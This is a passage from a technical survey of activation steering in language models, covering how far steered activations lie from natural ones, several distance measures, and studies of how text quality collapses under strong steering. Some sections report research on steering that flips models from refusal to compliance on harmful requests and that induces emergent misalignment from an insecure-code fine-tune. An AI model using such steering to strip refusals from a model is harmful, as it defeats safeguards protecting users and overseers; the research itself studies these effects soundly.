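The theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. If the steering shift is small enough, rounding removes it and the steered activation is identical to the natural one.

Rounding also weakens the counting argument. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most 65,536⁴⁰⁹⁶ values, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. With Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this at a length of about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts far longer ones. Some prompts must therefore share a stored activation, and counting no longer guarantees that any stored value is out of reach. Steered activations may still be unreachable in practice, since natural ones may fill only a tiny part of the possible values.

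Von Strauss ran 100,000 texts through Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. They repeated their experiments on a 4-bit version of the Llama model, and its steered activations also stayed far from any natural match.

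The larger gap is that the proof doesn't establish how close a steered activation comes to a natural one, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. That distance should matter more to later layers than whether an exact match exists, because their outputs change continuously with their input. SipIt gives only a rough estimate of it. When the nearest natural activation is the original token's, the distance is just the length of the shift, which the researcher chose. A search over all prompts might find a closer natural activation.

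*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures the relative error between steered activations and those that a prompt produces, in Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It reports that steering at all layers, with vectors trained together, can give activations faithful to the prompted ones, and that quite dissimilar sets of vectors can do this. These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out only an error of exactly zero.

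An activation that no prompt can produce can even have exactly the same effect on a later step as a natural prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves this for a single attention head, which outputs a weighted average of content from the tokens it reads. Suppose we add a token to the end of a prompt, and the head gives weight 3 to the old last token and 1 to the new one. Without the new token, the head's output is the same if the old token gets weight 4 and passes on a blend of three parts its own content to one part the new token's. The paper shows that some shift of the old token's activation achieves this, provided that some direction changes how much attention a token attracts without changing the content it passes on. The construction doesn't require that a prompt could produce the shifted activation.

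The match covers one head at one layer, with the other activations held fixed, and the shift is tailored to a particular attending token. For other attending tokens, the match may be inexact, with an error that grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set where it holds. Zhu and Zhu claim no equivalence for the whole model, and an ordinary steering vector, which is fixed in advance for every text, isn't designed to meet these conditions.

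## Measurement: norm ratios, Mahalanobis distance and density estimates

Mishra and colleagues proved that almost no steered activation equals a natural one, but their proof doesn't show how far apart the two are. The same shift can be large by one common measure and small by another.

An idealised case helps to compare these measures. Suppose natural activations have 4,096 dimensions, follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and typically have length 100. The distribution has principal axes, which are perpendicular directions along which activations vary independently. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 along one of them, the wide axis, and 0.5 along another, the narrow axis, so the narrow axis has a hundredth of the wide axis's variance. A steering vector shifts every activation by 15 units along one of these two axes.

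### Norm ratio and natural variation in length

The norm ratio, ‖x + αv‖ / ‖x‖, requires only the activation before and after steering. For a typical activation in the example, it is √(100² + 15²) / 100, or 1.01, when steering along either axis. Judging whether a ratio is large requires knowing how much the lengths of natural activations vary.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. They used ten text collections, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. The table gives the averages over all ten, at three quarters of each model's depth.

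| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no chat training) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

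The figures for all prompt tokens are so large because they pool positions with very different typical lengths. A very long first token is enough to cause this. If one token in a hundred is 50 times as long as the others, the coefficient of variation is 327 percent even when the other 99 have identical lengths. The choice of reference tokens can therefore change whether a steered activation counts as unusually long. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a norm ratio of 1.45 lengthens an average token by 3.6 standard deviations when the reference is generated tokens, but by only a third of a standard deviation when it is all prompt tokens.

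The coefficient also varies with the text and the layer. For the last prompt token, it ranges from 5 percent on biomedical questions to 13 percent on news articles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's spread to its design, which also normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward step. At intermediate layers of the Llama and Qwen models the coefficient is typically 10 to 15 percent, and in every model it is lowest after the last layer.

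The norm ratio compares an activation's length after steering with its length before. Comparing the steered length with natural lengths at the same layer and position is more informative. If natural lengths average 100 with a standard deviation of 12, a ratio of 1.14 takes an activation of length 88 to the average, but it takes one of length 115 to 131, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

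Neither number measures direction. A method that rescales each steered activation to its original length has a norm ratio of exactly 1 at every steering strength, even when the activation ends up almost parallel to v. An ordinary length is also weak evidence that the content is ordinary. When Aparin and Gaintseva trained classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from length alone, accuracy was 45 to 58 percent, close to guessing.

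### Position along the steering direction

The projection p = x·v is the activation's coordinate along the steering vector. If natural projections have mean m and standard deviation σ, the z-score is

z = (p − m) / σ

Steering raises the z-score by α/σ for every token. In the example, an average activation moves to z = 3 on the wide axis and z = 30 on the narrow one. The z-score requires estimating only the mean and σ, and two hundred independent activations are enough to estimate σ to within about 5 percent.

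Choosing the reference group is harder, because the same activation can be far from one group and close to another. Suppose projections average 0 on ordinary text and 20 on text that expresses the concept, with a standard deviation of 4 in both. A steered projection of 22 is then 5.5 standard deviations above the ordinary-text average, but only half a standard deviation above the average for text that expresses the concept.

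Herbster and colleagues use the second kind of reference for their target rule, and measure the aligned group's mean and standard deviation on responses to 50 training scenarios. They compute these statistics from activations averaged over whole responses, but they steer single tokens, and averaging narrows the spread. If the tokens in a 100-token response varied independently, the averages would have a tenth of the tokens' standard deviation, so three standard deviations of the averages would equal only 0.3 standard deviations of the tokens. Tokens in one response are correlated, so averaging narrows the spread by less than this. They also plot the projections of single tokens, and the two groups stay separate there.

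Researchers also use the spread along v to predict whether steering will work. Braun, for example, uses d′, the gap between the groups in standard deviations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares several separation metrics with steerability, which it defines as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against the multiplier. These metrics don't measure how much steering damages the text, since a well-separated concept may be easy to steer but still lead to broken text at high strength.

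The z-score along v also does not detect unusual combinations of coordinate values. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.95, an activation that is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean on one and 1.5 below its mean on the other almost never occurs, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Computing how rare the pair is requires the covariance of the two coordinates.

### Mahalanobis distance

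Mahalanobis distance includes every coordinate and every correlation:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. D² is the sum of the squared z-scores along the principal axes. The pair above has a D² of 90, a distance of 9.5, although neither coordinate is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its mean.

Write s = αv for the steering shift. Then

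D²(x + s) = (x − μ + s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ + s) = D²(x) + 2(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ s + sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s

The middle term combines two cross terms, which are equal because Σ⁻¹ is symmetric. It averages zero over natural activations because x − μ does, but it varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s). On average, steering therefore raises D² by sᵀΣ⁻¹s, the squared length of s measured in standard deviations.

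For Gaussian activations, each squared z-score has mean 1 and variance 2. In 4,096 dimensions, D² therefore averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √8192, or about 90. The 15-unit shift along the wide axis is three of that axis's standard deviations, so it adds 9 to D² on average. This is a tenth of the standard deviation of D², too small for any cut-off on D² to detect. The same shift along the narrow axis is 30 of that axis's standard deviations and adds 900, ten times the standard deviation of D².

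D² can miss an activation that is clearly unusual along one axis. The 95th percentile of natural D² is about 4,246, and an average activation has to move about 12 standard deviations along a single axis to reach it. A z-score along that axis would detect a much smaller shift.

Real steering vectors have components on many axes. Along the principal axes, sᵀΣ⁻¹s is the sum of each squared component divided by that axis's variance, so even small components on narrow axes can add a lot. If 99 percent of the shift's squared length lies along the wide axis and 1 percent along the narrow one, each axis adds about 9 to the sum. A mean-difference vector from a few hundred examples contains some estimation noise on every axis, so its Mahalanobis length may come more from that noise than from the concept.

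### Fitting the mean and covariance

*TrustMix* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect inputs unlike those a pretrained model saw in training, and finds that inverting the covariance matrix Σ takes negligible computation compared with training. Getting enough data is harder. In 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it can't be inverted unless it is made from at least 4,097 activations. A contrast set of 256 pairs supplies only 512 activations, which is too few.

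Even an invertible estimate of Σ exaggerates distances on new text. For Gaussian data, estimating Σ from n activations in d dimensions multiplies the average D² of new activations by about n / (n − d − 1). In 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 2 with 8,192 activations, so natural new activations average about 8,190, which is 45 standard deviations above the expected 4,096. With 100,000 activations the factor is 1.04, and the average is still almost two standard deviations too high. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so in practice even more activations are needed. Any cut-off therefore has to be set using activations that were not used to estimate Σ.

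Most researchers reduce the number of dimensions first. *N-GLARE* (2025), a method for judging a model's safety from its activations without generating text, computes the mean and covariance of activations recorded under benign conditions and keeps only the few directions of highest variance. This makes the fit feasible but discards the narrow axes. In the example, the shift that added 900 to D² disappears when the narrow axis is dropped. The wide-axis shift becomes easier to notice. With 50 dimensions, D² averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the extra 9 is almost one standard deviation.

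Heavy tails weaken the measure in another way. Suppose the overall scale of activations varies by 12 percent, about as much as it does among generated tokens in most of the models above. Because D² grows with the square of the scale, this alone gives natural D² a spread of about 24 percent, or almost 1,000. The narrow-axis shift, which was ten standard deviations under the Gaussian model, is then less than one. Scaling activations to length 1 before fitting would remove this spread and lose little, since layer normalisation discards the length anyway.

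Ranking scores avoids assuming a shape for the tails of their distribution. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) scores a prompt's activation and ranks it against the scores of held-out, in-distribution prompts, all taken at the same layer and at the last prompt token. Steering keeps its full strength up to a chosen rank, weakens linearly above it, and switches off when the score exceeds every reference score. The paper applies this check before steering, to find prompts that the contrast data covers poorly. The same ranking would work on steered activations.

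Pooling token positions distorts a covariance estimate more than a norm ratio. Suppose one token in a hundred has an activation of norm 5,000 along some direction, and the rest have norm 100 and barely vary along that direction. The pooled standard deviation along it is then about 500, so a steering shift of 100 in that direction is only 0.2 standard deviations, even though it is as long as a typical activation. Leaving out the first token or fitting each position separately avoids this.

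### Steering up to a Mahalanobis cut-off

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, apply Mahalanobis distance directly to steered activations. They collect last-token activations from prompts where the model shows the target behaviour and prompts where it does not, and compute the usual mean difference. They keep only the principal axes that explain 40 percent of the variance, fit a mean and covariance to the activations from the first group, and take the 95th percentile of that group's distances as a cut-off ε. For each token and layer, they choose the largest steering strength α that keeps the steered activation within the cut-off.

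The expansion of D² makes this a quadratic equation in α:

(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) α² + 2(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹v · α + D²(x) − ε² = 0

The rule takes the larger root. If there is no root, the line through x along v stays outside the allowed region at every α, and the rule picks the α that brings the activation closest to it.

The cut-off allows more movement along v when more axes remain. With 50 axes and Gaussian data, ε² is 67.5. If v lies along one axis and the other 49 contribute their average of 49, the activation can go √18.5, or 4.3, standard deviations past the positive mean. With 10 axes it can go about 3, and with all 4,096 about 12. A one-sided 95 percent limit on the projection onto v would be 1.6 standard deviations. The rule therefore counts positions along v that few natural examples reach as in-distribution, and because it maximises α, it moves most tokens to the limit.

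Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three open-ended tasks. They measured success as the share of previously unaligned answers that steering corrected, with a negative value when steering spoiled aligned answers. They measured text quality by perplexity. The baselines were the plain mean difference with a multiplier of 1, and MERA, an earlier method that raises each activation's projection to at least a fixed threshold.

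| Model | Multiplier 1: success / perplexity | Mahalanobis cut-off: success / perplexity | MERA: success / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 / 5.54 | 0.49 / 5.96 | 0.15 / 9.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.26 / 2.96 | 0.60 / 3.63 | 0.49 / 3.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 / 4.73 | 0.55 / 4.88 | 0.05 / 7.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 / 5.15 | 0.43 / 5.73 | 0.16 / 8.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.26 / 3.20 | 0.56 / 3.69 | 0.31 / 4.53 |
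| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 4.13 | 0.64 / 4.60 | −0.06 / 11.93 |

In all six models, the cut-off gave more successful steering than a multiplier of 1, at a slightly higher perplexity. This is good evidence that the rule finds useful strengths, but weaker evidence that distance predicts broken text, because the rule also sets a different strength for each token and skips layers where the vector separates the two groups poorly.

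MERA's high perplexities come mostly from the refusal task, where Gemma-2-2B's perplexity was 18.10 and it produced fragments such as "Here are some common amphe here for the". Vogels and colleagues attribute this to larger steering factors, and on that task MERA's average factor was 0.28, against 0.12 for their own method. But on a task about preferring immediate rewards, MERA's factor was also 0.28 and its perplexity was an ordinary 3.92, while their own method had a factor of 0.33 and a perplexity of 3.98. The comparison is rough because the factors multiply vectors of different lengths, but the steering factor alone doesn't explain the high perplexity on refusal. Comparing the Mahalanobis distances of MERA's activations on the two tasks would have been a more direct test. Vogels and colleagues also calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering dataset, so it may not have matched natural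 projections for refusal.

In ablations on Gemma-2-2B by Vogels and colleagues, keeping between 30 and 42 percent of the variance worked best, and loosening the cut-off slightly improved success. They attribute the first result to the difficulty of judging distances in many dimensions. An overfitted covariance would also produce it if the cut-off came from the same activations as the fit. With 200 activations and 100 axes, fresh activations average twice the expected D², so the rule would treat natural activations as outliers and steer too weakly. The ablations measured only steering success, so they don't show which setting best separates fluent text from broken text.

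The measure also depends on the assumption that shifts along wide axes are mild because natural activations already vary there. Aparin and Gaintseva found some evidence against this. Starting from steered activations, they rotated the part perpendicular to v by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), without changing the activation's length or concept score. Rotating toward random directions raised perplexity by 15 to 21 percent, while rotating toward high-variance principal directions raised it by 32 to 43 percent. Each figure averages only two experimental settings, so the difference could be due to chance. But a plausible explanation is that some axes are wide because they carry information that later layers use, so moving an activation along them changes what those layers compute.

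### An elliptical density model

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, build steering vectors from a model's own fine-tuning data, and justify this with a density model that includes the Gaussian as a special case. They assume an elliptical density,

p(h) ∝ |Σ|^(−1/2) · g(D²(h))

where g can be any nonnegative function. Activations with the same D² are equally likely, but the tails can be as heavy as g makes them. A second assumption is that a flat boundary, perpendicular to some principal axis u, separates the two classes, such as prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers.

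From these assumptions they prove that the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ points along u. Flipping the sign of an activation's coordinate on any other axis doesn't change its density, because D² depends on the squares of the coordinates. It doesn't change the activation's class either, because that depends only on the position along u. Every deviation along another axis therefore has an equally likely mirror image in the same class, and the two cancel in the class mean.

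Since u is perpendicular to the boundary, moving along u is the shortest way across. From an activation at distance t from the boundary, a step in a unit direction q must have length t / |u·q| to reach it, which is smallest when q = ±u. Under the same assumptions, moving along u also gives the smallest Mahalanobis length, because the shift s that minimises sᵀΣ⁻¹s for a given movement along u is proportional to Σu, which is a multiple of u.

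The theorem covers steering as far as the boundary, which is a small step. If the two classes are equal halves of one Gaussian cloud, activations are on average only 0.8 standard deviations from the boundary. Strong steering goes well past the boundary, and the theorem sets no limit on how far past it activations can go before they become unnatural.

The elliptical assumption also fails for the concepts where steering works best. If activations have an elliptical density in three or more dimensions, their projections onto any line through the centre are at least as common near the centre as further out, whatever g is. But Braun's plots for easily steered behaviours show two tight clusters that are fully separate along the line through their means, so projections are rare in the middle and common on either side. The assumption may fit better for concepts whose groups overlap.

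*Genesis Steering* measures behaviour and doesn't fit a density. Bodin and colleagues took one unit-length vector from each of seven safety datasets and added it, over a range of strengths, at layer 16 of Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A prompt counted as flipped if some strength switched the model's response between refusal and compliance without making the text incoherent. On Tülu, the three datasets from its own fine-tuning mixture averaged 0.957 on the resulting steerability score, against 0.891 for the four outside datasets. The gap was larger on Llama, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven, at 0.911 against 0.821. The advantage therefore seems to come from the three datasets themselves, whether or not the model trained on them.

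Bodin and colleagues also express steering strengths as multiples of the unscaled mean difference. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Tülu's response to the median prompt flipped at 0.8 to 2.5 times that difference, depending on the vector. At 2.5 times, an activation that starts at one class mean ends up past the other by 1.5 times the distance between the two means.

Bodin and colleagues also chose examples by membership scores, which estimate how likely a text was to be in a model's training data. On Llama, a vector built from the examples that one such score ranked highest produced degenerate output on 41 percent of prompts, against about 4 percent for vectors from random examples. They took this as a hint that the vector displaced activations more. But every vector had length 1 and the strengths covered the same range, so the bad vector didn't move activations any further in ordinary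 length. It did point in a different direction, with a cosine of 0.65 to the vector made from all the examples. Computing sᵀΣ⁻¹s for both vectors would show whether the bad one moves activations further in standard deviations.

### Log-density and nearest neighbours

Under a Gaussian model, the log-density of an activation is −D²/2 plus a constant. Steering lowers it by half the rise in D², so by 4.5 on the wide axis and 450 on the narrow one. The density therefore falls by factors of 90 and about 10¹⁹⁵, respectively. Both factors are hard to interpret on their own, because the log-densities of natural activations have a standard deviation of 45, and two ordinary activations can easily differ in density by a factor of 10²⁰.

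An activation can also have high density without being typical. The densest point of a Gaussian is its mean, where D² is zero, but in 4,096 dimensions practically no natural activation has a D² below 3,700. A shift that pulls activations toward the mean raises their density but makes them less like natural activations. A density check therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on D².

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a steered activation is from the closest, or k-th closest, activation in a stored bank of natural ones. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the bank contains the same activation from before steering, that is usually the closest, and the distance is α, as in the search by Mishra and colleagues. If it doesn't, everything in the bank may be far away. In the example, two independent activations are typically 141 units apart, and a 15-unit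 shift raises this to 142. Real activations cluster more than this Gaussian does, so their neighbours are closer and a shift is easier to detect, but finding those neighbours takes a large and varied bank.

A learned generative model, such as the diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained on activations, can represent clusters and curved shapes that a single Gaussian cannot. However, its estimate of which activations are natural depends on how well it was trained, and may be least accurate in the regions that strong steering reaches, because it has no training examples there.

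### Fréchet and earth mover's distance

These two measures compare whole sets of activations. The squared Fréchet distance, which is the version that papers usually report, uses the two means and covariances:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2))

Let the first set be natural activations and the second the same activations after adding a fixed s. The means differ by s, and the covariances are identical, because shifting every point equally leaves the spread unchanged. With Σ₁ = Σ₂ = Σ, the inner square root equals Σ and the trace is zero. That leaves

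F² = ‖s‖²

Earth mover's distance, W, is the smallest average distance over which one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other. Moving each x to its own steered version x + s costs ‖s‖ per point, so W is at most ‖s‖. No other pairing is cheaper. Whatever the pairing, the average displacement vector has to be the difference of the means, s, and the average length of a set of vectors is never less than the length of their average. So

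W = ‖s‖

Both results hold whatever the shape of the natural activation distribution. The researcher chose ‖s‖ in advance, so neither distance adds information about whether the direction is natural.

| Measure | 15 units along the wide axis | 15 units along the narrow axis |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| z-score along v, for an average activation | 3 | 30 |
| Average rise in D² | 9 | 900 |
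| Average fall in Gaussian log-density | 4.5 | 450 |
| Earth mover's distance | 15 | 15 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 225 | 225 |

Sampling noise can hide the fact that the earth mover's distance depends only on the length of the shift. If the reference set is a different sample of natural text, the measured distance includes the distance between two natural samples, which is large in many dimensions. As α increases, the measured distance therefore rises slowly at first, then faster. This curve can be mistaken for a property of the model, but it reflects only sampling noise and the length of the shift. Dividing the activations along each principal axis by their standard deviation before computing F² gives sᵀΣ⁻¹s, which does depend on the direction of the shift.

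The distances become informative again when the reference is a different group. Comparing steered negative activations with natural positive ones gives a squared Fréchet distance of ‖μ₋ + s − μ₊‖² plus the trace term. It is smallest at a multiplier of 1, where the remaining distance reflects how much the two groups differ in spread. *LinEAS* (2025) trains on this kind of comparison. It learns steering maps for all layers jointly so that the steered activations resemble a target set under a distributional distance, computed by sorting each feature's values. Pairing sorted values solves the earth mover's problem exactly for a single feature, but matching features one at a time does not constrain their correlations, so the activation with coordinates at 1.5 and −1.5 standard deviations would go undetected.

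Both measures can also depend on direction when the edit varies by token, as in causal interventions that replace part of an activation with part of one from another run.

### Measuring after the steering layer

Researchers can also compute these measures at later layers. There the shift varies between tokens because each layer responds differently to each activation, so Fréchet and earth mover's distance can differ from the length of the steering vector. *TrustMix* found that, in its deeper networks, averaging Mahalanobis distances over several intermediate blocks separated unusual inputs better than using the last layer alone. This gives some reason to measure at more than one layer, though the paper studied unusual inputs, not steering.

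An activation that steering pushes away from the natural distribution may also move back toward it in later layers. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations sit in separate regions that fill the activation space, and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back toward the natural ones in its region. If so, a large shift within one region fades over the following layers, while a small shift into another region changes the model's behaviour. Mahalanobis distance at the steering layer does not distinguish these two cases.

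Comparisons at later layers need a reference computed on the same text, because a steered model soon writes different text from an unsteered one, and different text produces different activations even without steering. Running the unsteered model on the steered model's output provides this reference. If that output is garbled, the unsteered activations will be unusual too, and the comparison will understate how far steering has moved activations from those on ordinary text.

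## Dose studies: how output quality falls as steering gets stronger

The distance between steered and natural activations matters for text quality only if it predicts worse text. Researchers usually start with a dose study, raising the steering strength in steps and scoring the output at each one. In these studies, text quality consistently holds up under weak steering and collapses under strong steering. Researchers rarely measure how far the activations have moved, so the studies provide limited evidence about what causes the collapse.

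### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues ran a dose study to support the usual account, which they stated as two assumptions about an activation manifold. They steered two chat models, Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14. Their three datasets were a personality classification task called Psychopathy, open-ended questions called PowerSeeking, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench.

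Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of a question's two prepared answers. Preference is the log-odds between the two, log(p₊/p₋). If the answers have probabilities p₊ = 0.02 and p₋ = 0.01, preference is 0.69 and utility is −3.48. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.024 and 0.006, preference doubles and utility stays the same. If it changes them to 0.004 and 0.001, preference also doubles, but utility falls to −5.29.

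This split assumes that steering damages the positive and negative answers equally. If it damaged the positive answer more, part of the damage would appear as a loss of preference.

As the strength m grows in either direction, preference first changes almost in proportion to m, then nonlinearly, and finally levels off. Utility stays near its maximum in a narrow range around m = 0, declines outside it, and then also levels off. In some cases, utility rises slightly under weak steering before it falls.

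*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the proportional stage. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it, with the two effects adding in log-odds. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on five persona datasets, this account predicted the model's answer probabilities at strengths left out of the fit with an average correlation of 0.98. The model only had to answer yes or no in all five datasets, so the result supports a regular effect on the concept but doesn't show how steering affects the quality of generated text.

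### The validity-decay formula

Xu and colleagues explain both curves with one quantity, D(m), the average validity of the steered activations. It runs from 0 to 1. For positive strengths they choose

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

and for negative strengths the same formula with its own constants m₋, L₋ and p₋. Each constant has a geometric reading:

- m₊ is the strength at which the steering line crosses the manifold, where D equals 1.
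- L₊ sets how far past that point steering can go before validity drops much. It should be large if v runs along the manifold and small if v cuts across it.
- p₊ sets how fast validity falls once the activation is far away.

Utility is then βD(m) + b, where β and b are constants, so it changes with m only through D(m). Preference is (km + β′)D(m) + b′. The term km is the push along the concept direction, and multiplying it by D(m) shrinks that push as validity drops.

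The table shows an example with m₊ = 0, L₊ = 16 and p₊ = 1, where utility is 6D − 4 and preference is (m − 2)D.

| Strength m | Validity D | Utility | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.06 | −3.6 | 0.8 |

Preference rises by 2 as the steering strength m goes from 0 to 2, but by only 0.2 from m = 4 to m = 8, while utility keeps falling. At large m, the product of the push and the decay scales as m^(1 − 2p₊), so preference falls back toward b′ if p₊ is above ½, levels off above b′ if p₊ is exactly ½, and keeps rising if p₊ is below ½.

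Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to the measured curves and report R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the formula accounts for. R² was at least 0.96 in every setting for utility and above 0.95 in most settings for preference, where the lowest value was 0.83.

### What the good fits establish

A good fit shows that the formula has the right shape, but it is weak evidence that distance from a manifold produces that shape. Xu and colleagues assumed the distance and never measured it, and the formula's only input is the steering strength m.

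The formula can also fit almost any smooth curve that has a single peak and levels off on both sides, because its utility curve has eight free constants (three for each side, plus β and b). One set of fits required the two sides to meet at m = 0, which removes only one of these constants.

Some of the constants are also hard to estimate separately. Near the peak, D is approximately 1 − p₊(m − m₊)²/L₊, so the data there determine only the ratio p₊/L₊. Interpreting L₊ as the angle between the steering line and the manifold requires good measurements far from the peak. One could test this interpretation directly by using recorded activations to estimate distances from the manifold, then checking whether vectors with a larger fitted L₊ leave the natural region more slowly.

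The formula also conflicts with the assumption behind it, which is that validity falls as steering moves away from zero in either direction. If m₊ is 2 and the other constants are as in the table, D is 0.8 at m = 0 and rises to 1 at m = 2. The unsteered activation, which is natural by definition, would then be less valid than a steered one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the starting point may not lie exactly on what they call the utility manifold. A simpler explanation is that a small push can make the prepared answers more likely for reasons unrelated to naturalness, for example because their style differs from the model's own.

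If validity is a property of the activations, a single D should fit both the preference and utility curves, but the formulas use separate terms for each. Fitting one shared D would have been a stricter test, and the existing data would have allowed it.

Changing a model's weights produces similar curves. Xu and colleagues fitted the same formulas to two kinds of weight change in a feed-forward layer. One retrains the layer's weights directly, and the other, LoRA, adds a small trained correction to them. When they scaled each change up and down by m, both gave curves of the same general shape, with fits about as good. Weight changes could also push activations off the manifold, so this result is compatible with the manifold account. But the curves would also appear if any large enough edit damages a trained network, whatever the mechanism, so they don't show that the problem is specific to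 adding a fixed vector.

The most demanding test applied constants fitted on training questions, unchanged, to new ones. For steering vectors, utility transferred well, with an R² of 0.96 or higher in 17 of 18 settings and 0.37 in the other. Preference transferred less well, with values from −0.14 to 0.99. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than guessing the average. Predictions for weight edits were sometimes far worse, with an R² as low as −12.03 for preference on Qwen. One likely reason is that a weight edit moves each activation by an amount that depends on the input, while a fixed vector moves them all equally. The test therefore shows that damage from a given vector depends on strength in much the same way across questions, but not that distance accounts for the damage.

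Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which rewards preference while keeping both prepared answers likely. On Gemma, SPLIT vectors scored 1.85 out of 2 for concept expression on AxBench, compared with 1.16 for mean-difference vectors. On an average that also counts fluency and instruction-following, SPLIT scored 1.65 and mean difference scored 1.06. SPLIT has no term for distance from natural activations, so its success supports the separation of preference and utility but is not evidence about the manifold.

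### Collapse in a 27-billion-parameter model

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, scored generated answers, whereas the utility score doesn't require the model to write anything. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated topics. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to the original model. In the strength study, they added it at each of layers 0 to 15.

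The test set contained 313 harmful requests. A judge model rated the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 passed. Refusals can pass too, because the score measures sense and relevance, not safety.

| Strength α | Coherent answers | Mean coherence | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 94.1 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 2 | at least 27 (8.6%) | not given | 27 (8.6%) |
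| 2.5 | at least 117 (37.4%) | not given | 117 (37.4%) |
| 3 | 63 (20.1%) | 26.4 | 40 (12.8%) |
| 5 | 4 (1.3%) | 4.3 | 0 |

The lower bounds at α = 2 and 2.5 come from the last column, which counts only coherent answers. The true coherent share at α = 2 is probably much higher than 8.6 percent, because refusals also count as coherent. The coherent share fell from at least 37 percent at α = 2.5 to 20 percent at α = 3.

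Harmful answers became rarer beyond α = 2.5 because most of the model's outputs were no longer answers, not because it had become safe again. One output at α = 3 began with the same tag repeated four times, and one at α = 5 consisted of little more than formatting markers. Five strengths are too few to show whether the collapse was sudden, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it was.

A strength of 3 did no comparable damage at layers 22 to 25, where all 313 answers were coherent with a vector from a control model fine-tuned on secure code. Both the vector and the layers differ, so this comparison can't show which one explains the result. The number of steered layers also matters, because the residual stream is a running total. The difference at layer 15 already includes the differences from earlier layers, and adding a vector at every layer counts them again. If the difference grew evenly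 from layer 0 to layer 15 without changing direction, and the layers in between didn't change their outputs in response, then at α = 1 the activation after layer 15 would have moved by 8.5 times the natural difference there. Under these assumptions, all 313 answers stayed coherent after a shift much larger than the one fine-tuning produces.

Smaller differences in these results may not be reliable, because two figures for what appears to be the same setting (the insecure-code vector at α = 3 and layers 22 to 25) disagree. The share of coherent harmful answers is 23.3 percent in the main comparison and 33.6 percent in the comparison of layers. The fall from 313 coherent answers to 4 is far larger than this discrepancy.

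### Invented facts, then repetition

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested steering on summarisation, where the output can be checked against a source text. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. Their mean-difference vectors, each built from 100 pairs of texts, changed a summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. Steering strengths ranged from −5 to 5.

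Quality fell substantially in all models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. The summaries first became unfaithful. For example, a model steered toward positive sentiment sometimes added good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, the text turned into repeated words associated with the steering direction.

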